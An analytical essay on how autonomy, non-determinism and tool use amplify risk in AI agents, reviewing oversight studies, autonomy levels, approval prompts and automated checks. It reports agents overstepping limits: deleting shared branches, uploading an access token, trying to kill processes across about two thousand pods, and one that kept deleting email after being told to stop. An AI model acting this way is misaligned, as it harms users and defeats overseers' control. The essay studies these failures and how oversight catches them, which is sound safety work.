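# Autonomy, non-determinism and tool use as amplifiers of risk in AI agents

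## AI agents and what it means to amplify risk

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take several steps towards a goal. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent can also open files, run programs, search the web, send email or make payments, then use the results in its next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle bank transactions, often with nobody checking each step.

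Three properties of agents often come up in discussions of their safety. Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without a person directing or approving its steps. Non-determinism means that the same agent, given the same task under the same conditions, can act differently from one run (a complete attempt at the task) to the next. Tool use is how the agent interacts with anything outside itself. Some tools only read, while others, called action tools, change things. Each property is often said to make harm more likely, more severe or harder to foresee. Whether it amplifies risk depends partly on what is meant by that phrase, which is imprecise.

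### One small task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project.

The harness, which is the software around the model, places the user's request at the end of a longer text called the prompt. Before the request come general instructions, a list of the available tools and their inputs, a statement of what the agent may do, and the folder it is working in. The model then generates either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run some function. In Bolin's example, the model cannot open the README itself, so it generates a tool call for a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The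 next response might be another tool call to edit the file. The loop continues until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, in this case a sentence reporting that it has added the diagram. The user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the full history in the prompt.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back, and that its main output is usually the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. Someone who reads only the agent's closing message gets the model's account of the work without seeing the code.

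When the model requests a tool call, the harness checks permissions before acting. It can run the call, refuse it, or pause and ask the user for approval. An employee of a leading AI lab interviewed for *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) wanted these approval prompts to offer clear options, such as allowing an action once, always or never. Codex limits the model both through its prompt, which includes instructions on which folders it may write to and when to ask before running a command, and through a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands that limits access to files and the network. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere need their own guardrails.

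Writing a rule in an agent's prompt does not enforce it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers of agents at IBM, one of whom worried that an agent could violate the rules in its prompt, which made them "not really constraints". Another had built an agent that asked for confirmation before it ran a function to delete a policy. If the harness enforces that pause, it holds whatever the model generates, but a pause that exists only in the prompt depends on the model following the instruction.

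Each of the three properties relates to a part of this loop. Autonomy depends on how many times the loop runs before a person checks or approves the work. Non-determinism comes mainly from the model's response, which the software usually samples from several possible continuations. Tool use is the step the harness carries out, and its importance depends on what the tools connect to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the environment as a separate layer alongside the model, harness and tools, because the data the same agent can access and the stakes involved are different on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

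### Risk, causes and amplifiers

The standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper that takes many of its examples from nuclear power. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

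R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The set for the README agent might include a wrong diagram (fairly likely, trivial), an overwritten paragraph (less likely, annoying) and a deleted project folder (rare, possibly very damaging). Kaplan and Garrick add a residual entry for scenarios nobody has thought of, which seems wise for agents.

They objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and wanted "and" in place of "times". Suppose one agent destroys an hour's work in one run out of a hundred, and another destroys ten thousand hours' work in one run out of a million. Both lose a hundredth of an hour per run on average, but few companies would be indifferent between them. Paté-Cornell (2025) still characterises risk by both the probabilities and the consequences of failure scenarios.

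A single number is convenient for comparing two set-ups, however, and the obvious choice is expected harm, which multiplies each scenario's probability by its damage and adds the results. Kaplan and Garrick accept this kind of summary but warn that it loses a great deal of information. Expected harm is therefore a reasonable first comparison, provided someone then checks how much of it comes from common small losses and how much from rare large ones.

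The same paper separates a hazard, which is a source of danger, from risk, which includes the chance that the source actually does damage. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, crossing it in a liner much less so, and the ocean is the same in both cases. With agents, the sources of danger include:

- an error by the model;
- a misaligned goal, where the agent pursues something its developers or users did not intend;
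- misuse by the person giving the instructions;
- an attack, such as prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

These are causes of harm. An amplifier is a property that raises the probability or severity of harm from a cause of this kind. For a single cause, the relation looks like this:

expected harm per run = c × h × x

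Here *c* is the chance that the cause occurs in a run, *h* the chance that it then leads to harm, and *x* the average damage when it does. An amplifier raises *h* or *x*, so it would have no effect if *c* were zero. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates amplification by comparing a chatbot with an agent working in a financial account. People can usually check and correct the chatbot's false statement, while the agent may turn the same underlying error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

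The distinction between causing and amplifying risk is not always clear, because some tools introduce new causes. A tool that reads the inbox exposes an agent to prompt injection by email, which raises *c* in the formula, while tools that take actions affect severity. Calling both effects "amplification" hides that they need different remedies, because filtering inputs does little about a deletion that nobody can undo.

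### Changing one property at a time

The distinction suggests a test. Change one property, hold the rest fixed, and ask whether the expected harm changes.

Mohanty gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes every message that fits either one. The mistake comes from an ambiguous instruction and how the model interpreted it. A chatbot that interpreted the instruction the same way would, at worst, have produced a bad list.

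The effect of autonomy can be isolated by keeping the model, the instruction and the delete tool the same and adding an approval prompt that shows how many messages will be deleted. If some users see "4,000 messages" and decline, *h* falls, and the size of the fall measures how much the missing approval had contributed. The effect of tool use can be isolated by removing the prompt and replacing permanent deletion with a move to a trash folder. Misreadings are then as frequent as before, but *x* is far smaller. Non-determinism is harder to isolate. A fair comparison keeps the average rate of misreadings the same and changes only whether they occur on the same instructions every time or vary from run to run.

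Clean comparisons like these are rare outside the laboratory. A company that stops approving each step often gives the agent longer tasks and wider access around the same time, and accident reports almost never include a second run with only one thing changed. The result also depends on how harm is counted. An agent without approval prompts might do as much harm per run as one with them, but ten times as much per year because its owner starts ten times as many runs. The result depends on the agent's other properties too. Removing approvals should change little if the agent can only read public web pages.

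An amplifier can raise how often harm occurs or how bad it is. It can also raise how uncertain people are about either, which expected harm does not capture. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this in a second version of their definition. They treated the frequency φ of each scenario as itself unknown and put a probability distribution over it in place of the single *p*:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

Suppose the best estimate for each of two agents is one harmful run in a thousand. The first estimate rests on a hundred thousand test runs, and the second on twenty clean runs plus a guess from similar products. The expected harm is the same, but the second agent could easily be far worse than its estimate, because an agent that fails once in fifty runs would still get through twenty tests without a failure about two times in three. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who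 knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. A property that hides a hazard can therefore raise expected harm as well as uncertainty, if people leave out precautions they would otherwise have taken.

### Whose list of properties?

There is no agreed list of the properties that make agents risky. Chan, Salganik and colleagues proposed an early and influential one in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), when programs that chained model calls together to complete a task were still new. They named four characteristics: underspecification (the system reaches a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact (it affects the world with no human in between), goal-directedness and long-term planning. They deliberately left out autonomy because the word covers several things worth distinguishing. Their example was factory robots, many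 of which are highly autonomous but work only within the factory and affect only the product they make. The example is also a good argument for the change-one-property test, since it describes a machine with a lot of autonomy and very little reach. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agents, uses the same four characteristics and adds that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

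In a working paper published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in March 2026, Mohanty lists five features of AI agents: autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence on the environment, and adaptability. The paper draws on interviews with people at AI companies and research organisations. It makes a modest claim about amplification, which is that familiar risks such as malicious use and discrimination still apply and the agentic context "may amplify them". For multi-step action, one industry leader offered Mohanty a formula, the probability of error times the number of steps. This is a rough guide for short chains but overstates the risk for long ones. With a 1% chance of error at each of a hundred steps, it gives 100%, whereas the chance of at least one error is about 63% if errors are independent. The formula also leaves out whether anybody catches the error, which depends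 partly on how autonomously the agent acts.

Two more lists partly overlap with these. Syed and colleagues name temporal extent, environmental reach, reduced oversight density, multi-agent dynamics and open-endedness. Gupta, Arief and de Lemos, in *Agentic AI vs Non-Agentic AI*, grade systems on autonomy, goals, planning, tool use, memory and guardrails. At the low end of their scale, the agent finds a flight, and the human enters the details and pays. At the high end, the agent checks the calendar, books and pays for the flight, and picks another if the first has sold out.

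| Source | Nearest to autonomy | Nearest to tool use | Nearest to non-determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Directness of impact | No separate entry | None |
| Mohanty | Autonomy | Tool use, influence | None |
| Syed and colleagues | Reduced oversight density | Environmental reach | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | Autonomy | Tool use | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Autonomy | Environment complexity | Reproducibility, as a risk that follows from adaptability |

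The gap in the last column is probably there because most of these lists try to capture what separates agents from earlier systems, and chatbots also vary from one answer to the next. Gupta and colleagues go further and describe non-agentic systems, including language models in advisory roles, as producing deterministic outputs, which is wrong for most chatbots as people use them. Variation can still matter more in agents than in chatbots, because an agent's odd action in one run out of a hundred may delete a folder, while a chatbot's odd answer at the same rate is a nuisance.

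Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all with some experience of dealing with the risks of agents that serve users directly. Their most common concern was inaccuracy (19 of the 35), made worse by errors that compound over many steps. Others were actions that nobody could explain or trace (16), leaks of confidential or personal information (14), and attacks on or damage to the resources an agent can reach (10). Eight developers raised violations of the agent's rules, which Lee and colleagues link to autonomy. Eight raised reproducibility, including one who had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries and found it more adaptable "at a cost of repeatability".

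These figures count what came up in interviews of about an hour at a single company, each starting from principles the developer had picked from a list. They are evidence of what developers notice, but not good evidence of how often anything goes wrong. The developers' responses to the risks may be more informative. When asked to analyse one risk their team had tried to reduce, 7 developers described limits on autonomy, such as approval steps, and 8 described limits on the tools or on how the agent could use them. Fifteen had restricted the agent's adaptability with predefined workflows, hard-coded parts or fixed response formats, largely to make its behaviour more predictable. All of these measures had drawbacks, and one developer remarked that the more a team limits the tools, the less valuable the agent becomes. Seventeen also worried about inconsistency in their controls, many of which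 relied on a second language model to check the first.

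## Autonomy: definition and measurement

The IBM developers who added approval steps treated autonomy as something they could reduce without changing the rest of the agent. People also use "autonomy" for a stage that AI systems reach as they improve, for example when they call a new model more autonomous because it finishes longer tasks. These two meanings need different measurements, and confusing them makes it hard to tell whether autonomy itself adds to risk.

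### Capability, tools and goals

Autonomy, as used so far, is the extent to which an agent acts without supervision. Capability is what the agent can do, however closely it is supervised. The two often increase together, because people give more latitude to agents that seldom fail, but neither requires the other. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that a highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action. A weak agent can also work alone if its tasks are simple and well defined.

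Tool access is also separate from autonomy. As a counterpart to the factory robot, Feng and colleagues describe an agent that works through many sums in the background, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. The opposite case is an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

Goal complexity is how much planning a goal demands. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives "make money" as its example of a high-level goal, and counts an agent as able to pursue such goals if it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions. The complexity of an agent's goal doesn't determine how closely the agent is supervised. An agent that sends meeting reminders can run unsupervised for months without coming near even this low threshold, and a programmer can approve every command of an agent that is writing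 a compiler.

Even researchers who keep these properties apart define autonomy differently. Feng and colleagues define it by how far developers design an agent to work without its user, and the user can be another AI agent. An agent that constantly checks with a second agent would therefore rate low on autonomy even if no person saw the exchange, which makes the definition awkward for studying risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines autonomy more loosely, as independence from human direction and oversight, and treats it as a feature of a particular deployment. This definition is probably more useful for studying accidents, since it covers what the user did as well as what the developer planned.

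### One agent in two configurations

Feng and colleagues illustrate their scheme with an agent whose user wants a report on generative AI use in the United States. The agent can search the web, download data, run code and write documents. Suppose its developer offers two configurations, and the model, tools and request are the same in both.

In one configuration, the harness pauses before every tool call so the user can approve it. The user reads the search query, then sees which dataset the agent is about to download, then reads the analysis script before it runs. If the dataset covers the wrong years, the user can object before anything depends on it. In the other configuration, the harness carries out every call immediately, and the user sees a finished report that may be based on the wrong dataset.

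Changing an agent's level of autonomy can take a single line of code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting for human input in AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. On "always", the agent asks for a person's input after each step. On "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop, and on "never", it does not wait for input. Similarly, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, must approve each action by default but can switch to automatic approval.

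The agent is equally capable whether or not a user has to approve its actions, and a benchmark that runs it without a user would give it the same score either way. Autonomy is therefore at least partly a design choice. The model also has some influence, because it may stop to ask a question when the harness doesn't force it to. The user has some too, since someone who approves two hundred requests without reading them gives the agent almost as much autonomy as if no approval were required. Capability limits how much autonomy is useful, because an agent that gets stuck every few steps is not much use unattended.

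It is also unclear what counts as a step. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. It would be if autonomy were measured by the number of approvals, but the answer is less obvious if the mouse-click approvals concern trivial actions and the single approval comes just before the agent uses what it has found.

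### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels according to the role left to the user. Applied to the report on generative AI, the levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the work, and calls on the agent for searches, summaries or code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, shares out the tasks and can take over any of them |
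| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and answers the agent's questions, but may be unable to take control |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log, with an emergency off-switch as the only control |

The scheme is easy to understand and makes developers state what they expect of the user. It is harder to apply to an agent that pauses at every step. The user only approves actions, which sounds like level 4, yet Feng and colleagues give consultation before each action as an example of low autonomy. The levels describe the kind of user involvement more than how often it happens.

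A difference of one level may also matter little for risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks to approve. If both agents were tested for safety without a user, the level 4 agent would pass, even though one careless click would make it about as dangerous as the level 5 agent.

The same level number means different things in different autonomy schemes, several of which Cihon and colleagues compare. For cars, level 4 means the vehicle provides its own fallback. In a scheme based on human oversight, it means the AI acts and then informs a person. In a scheme based on task evaluations, it means the system can do a day's work, such as replicating a machine-learning paper, so it describes capability rather than autonomy.

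Staufer and colleagues applied the five user roles to 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. They selected only products with at least level 2 autonomy in some form, and rated the most capable version of each that a customer could readily set up. Chat assistants with tools are mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, are at levels 4 to 5. On platforms for building business agents, a person designs the agent at level 1 or 2, but the deployed agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a change in a database.

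These ranges are rough, and one product can cover most of the scale. An assistant's ordinary chat is level 1, while its "deep research" mode can reach level 5. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying, and Staufer and colleagues put it at levels 2 to 4. They worry that its users may not anticipate when a request will lead to real actions. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once it has a query, and they put it at levels 4 to 5.

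The Index also records what developers disclose about safety. For 25 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Information was missing for 66% of the safety entries for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products, so the types of product that reach the highest levels of autonomy also disclose the least. Autonomy may not be the reason, because the big AI labs publish the most about safety and make several of the chat products.

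All of this comes from public documents, demonstrations and a few replies from developers. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a company that publishes no safety results may still have some. Nor does a rating based on documents show whether the agent really pauses where its developer says it does. For this, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The tester picks a success threshold and runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If the agent falls short, a user first helps only by approving or rejecting actions, then gives more help each round until the agent passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level.

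This procedure would identify an agent that cannot proceed without approval, but its results also depend on capability. If two agents have the same harness, with no compulsory pauses, the one with the better model will pass with less help and be rated more autonomous. Lowering the threshold would raise both agents' autonomy levels. The procedure usefully measures how much help an agent needs, but a company may supervise the agent far more or far less than that.

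### Reading the harness's code

Autonomy can also be assessed by reading an agent's code without running it. Cihon and colleagues did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, scoring each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes concern impact: which actions the agent can take, and whether it runs in a protected environment or directly on the user's machine. The other three concern oversight: whether the number of exchanges between agents has a limit, whether a person stays in the loop, and whether anyone can see what the system is doing.

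Most of the scoring relies on specific settings. For human involvement, the "always" setting counts as lower autonomy, "terminate" or a mixture as middle, and "never" as higher. Seven of the ten applications were rated higher-autonomy on human involvement, and eight were on actions, generally because they could execute arbitrary code. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings. An exception was Composio, a platform on which users build their own agents, which consistently ran code outside the protected environment. The widespread use of defaults suggests that whoever sets them has considerable influence over how much supervision agents get, though ten applications is a small sample.

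Code inspection avoids the expense and risk of running a possibly dangerous agent, but it is less objective than it sounds. Three researchers scored the applications, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools that do not appear in the framework's settings.

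A single setting can also mislead about how much a person is involved. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. In a system with several agents, one may talk to the user while the others work unsupervised. Dream Team, a software development application, and GraphRAG, which answers questions from documents, both have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that do not, but their final scores for human involvement put Dream Team in the higher category and GraphRAG in the lower one.

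The method counts impact as part of autonomy, which is a bigger problem for studying amplifiers. If a developer lets an agent execute code but a person still approves every command, the agent's autonomy score goes up even though the supervision has not changed. Researchers who found that high-scoring agents did more harm could not tell whether the cause was a lack of supervision or powerful tools. The oversight scores are closer to autonomy in the narrower sense, and it seems better to treat the impact scores as a measure of tool use.

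Feng and colleagues instead object that code does not capture how the user and the agent interact. A setting shows that the harness will ask for approval, but not whether the user reads the request or how often the model chooses to stop and ask.

### How much autonomy people give agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of agents in use, based on data from Claude Code and from its public API, through which other companies' software calls the Claude models. Anthropic could reconstruct whole sessions from the Claude Code data, but people overwhelmingly use that product to write software. The API data covered thousands of customers and many kinds of agent, but Anthropic could not reliably link one request to the next.

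For Claude Code, the study measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Turns in which the agent worked alone for long stretches were therefore a tiny part of ordinary use.

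Turn length rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that capability was not the only cause, and suggests that users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. That is plausible, but turn length is a crude measure of autonomy. Faster models and sub-agents working in parallel both shorten turns without any change in supervision. A 40-minute turn might contain hundreds of edits or one very slow test.

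Approval habits are more direct evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for users with about 10 sessions to around 9% for experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. These figures don't show whether stepping in later prevents as much harm as checking each action.

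Experience may not explain all of the increase. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted automatic approval from the start. The default settings also matter, because new users who want automatic approval first have to find out how to switch it on.

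Claude Code limited its own autonomy to some extent by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Reading the harness's code would not reveal this behavior. The study cannot show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

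Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, had Claude rate each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Automatic checks on whether a computer system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and some that did, such as planting back doors to steal access keys, were probably safety tests. Claude judged that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible.

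The 73% figure leaves about 270,000 calls in the sample with no apparent human involvement, and Anthropic regards it as an upper bound. When its researchers checked the ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it had found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none, for instance because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. The figure could also be too low, since a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Claude rated each call using only the instructions and conversation that came with it and could not see the rest of the agent's work, so a harmless-looking call that formed part of a harmful sequence might have received a low risk score.

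The sample counts tool calls, so an agent that makes a thousand small edits counts a thousand times as much as one that makes a single bank transfer. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Anthropic also left out groups of actions that only a few customers performed, which protects privacy but may hide unusual and risky uses. The breakdown by difficulty may be more informative than the average. Some human involvement was present in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

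Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this figure does not measure how closely anyone supervised it.

### Task length

The best-known figures in discussions of autonomy come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks to establish how long they take. The agent then makes six independent runs at each one, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has this form:

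P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of 40 hours and *β* set to 1 for illustration, the agent would succeed at 80% of ten-hour tasks.

The figures have grown quickly. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by March 2026. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks that the model could not do. METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

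METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the times humans take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon between 17 and 92 hours. The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI.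 In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

None of these numbers measures autonomy in the sense of acting without supervision. METR states in its FAQ that the time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously, but METR (2026) has also described the method as measuring "autonomous capabilities", which can easily mislead readers. Every agent in the test works without a user, so the differences in their scores come from what they can do rather than how much they are supervised. An agent with a time horizon of a week would still have very little autonomy in a harness that paused at every step.

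The horizon also differs from the agent's working time, because it is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. This weakens a comparison in Anthropic's study between Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours and the longest Claude Code turns, which last 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests from this comparison that people give agents less latitude than they can handle, but warns that the figures are not directly comparable. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since an agent working at five times human speed would do in 42 minutes what takes a person three and a half hours. The median turn of 45 seconds better supports Anthropic's conclusion, though many turns were probably small requests that needed no more time.

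Time horizons are also poor evidence of how well an agent judges when to stop and ask, which matters a great deal once nobody is approving each step. METR's standard tasks have clear goals and success criteria that a computer can check. The November results were weaker on more open-ended work. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is only indirect evidence, because designing evaluations is a different skill from recognising a consequential action. But an agent could have a very long time horizon and still be poor at noticing when a person would want to see its next command before it runs.

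## Whether less human supervision leads to more harm

If an agent runs a command that its user would have wanted to see first, this matters only if the user would have stopped it. The usual argument that autonomy adds to risk takes this for granted. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody wanted.
2. People who check those actions catch some of them before they take effect.
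3. An agent with more autonomy gives people fewer chances to check.
4. Agents act too fast for people to make up for this by stepping in later.

More harmful actions therefore take effect as autonomy increases, even if agents make no more mistakes when nobody is supervising them. In the earlier formula, *c* stays the same and *h* goes up, so autonomy is purely an amplifier.

Few dispute that agents sometimes take harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal but went further than the user intended. Blocking such an action prevents the harm whatever its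 cause, so the dispute is mostly about whether people do block it.

### How much human review catches

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's first count and 97% by a later one in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

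To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may read more carefully when their own files are at stake, which they weren't in this test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to change the default.

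Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a much higher figure with people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 60% of this overreach. The prompts were in plain language, the study took about eleven minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Some of the overreach was also fairly innocent. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

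People aren't especially good at reviewing finished work either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the available tests did not reveal. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A failed test made them more careful, but not for long. They caught half of the hidden defects in tasks right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven cases is very few, but the pattern fits the decline over Anthropic's sessions.

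These rates determine how much protection is lost when review is removed. If reviewers catch a share *r* of harmful actions, the remaining 1 − *r* take effect, so removing the review multiplies the number that take effect by 1/(1 − *r*).

| Study | Share caught | Harmful actions or defects that get through without review, relative to with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 1.05 times |
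| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | 1.16 times |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 1.65 times |
| Yan | 60% | 2.5 times |

The second premise is true in every row, but the amplification ranges from negligible to large. The calculation counts all harmful actions equally. If people mostly catch the worst ones, and the public post in Yan's study is slight evidence that they do, removing review would cause more harm than the table indicates.

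The second premise probably weakens as agents improve. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews described becoming "mindless" once the AI was clearly doing a good job. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them.

Removing human review is also different from replacing it with an automated check. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to its testers, so it would have let 116 through where the testers let through 910. That improvement comes from adding the check, and is little evidence of what removing the people would do. On this evidence, reviewers who approve commands out of habit add very little to a good automated check, since the testers caught only 6 commands that the check missed and using both would have let 110 through.

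A careful human reviewer may catch some harmful actions that the check allows. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people had probably stopped a few that the check would have allowed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to, for instance by treating a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

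### Watching and interrupting

Approving each step is only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. This is an objection to the third premise, because someone who switches off approval prompts can put the effort into one of these instead. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that time may be better spent reviewing plans than answering prompts, although an agent can still carry out a good plan with a bad command.

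Monitoring is the closest substitute for approval. Anthropic's experienced users seem to rely on it, since they approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. However, monitoring only works if someone is watching. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser, and eight of them wanted to leave it running while they did something else and check the results later.

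Checking the agent's work afterwards was difficult. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the interface displayed every step the agent had taken. Another group of 12 used a redesigned display and found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

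Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the agent is doing. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second and its user needs ten seconds to notice and press stop. The user loses twenty emails, which is limited damage. The damage can be far greater when a single command does it all at once. In one session at Anthropic, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, but a person watching the screen would have had almost no time to react.

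An interruption also has to stop the agent. Yan mentions an agent that kept deleting a safety researcher's email after the researcher told it to stop. An instruction to stop, like a pause for approval, is dependable only if the harness enforces it.

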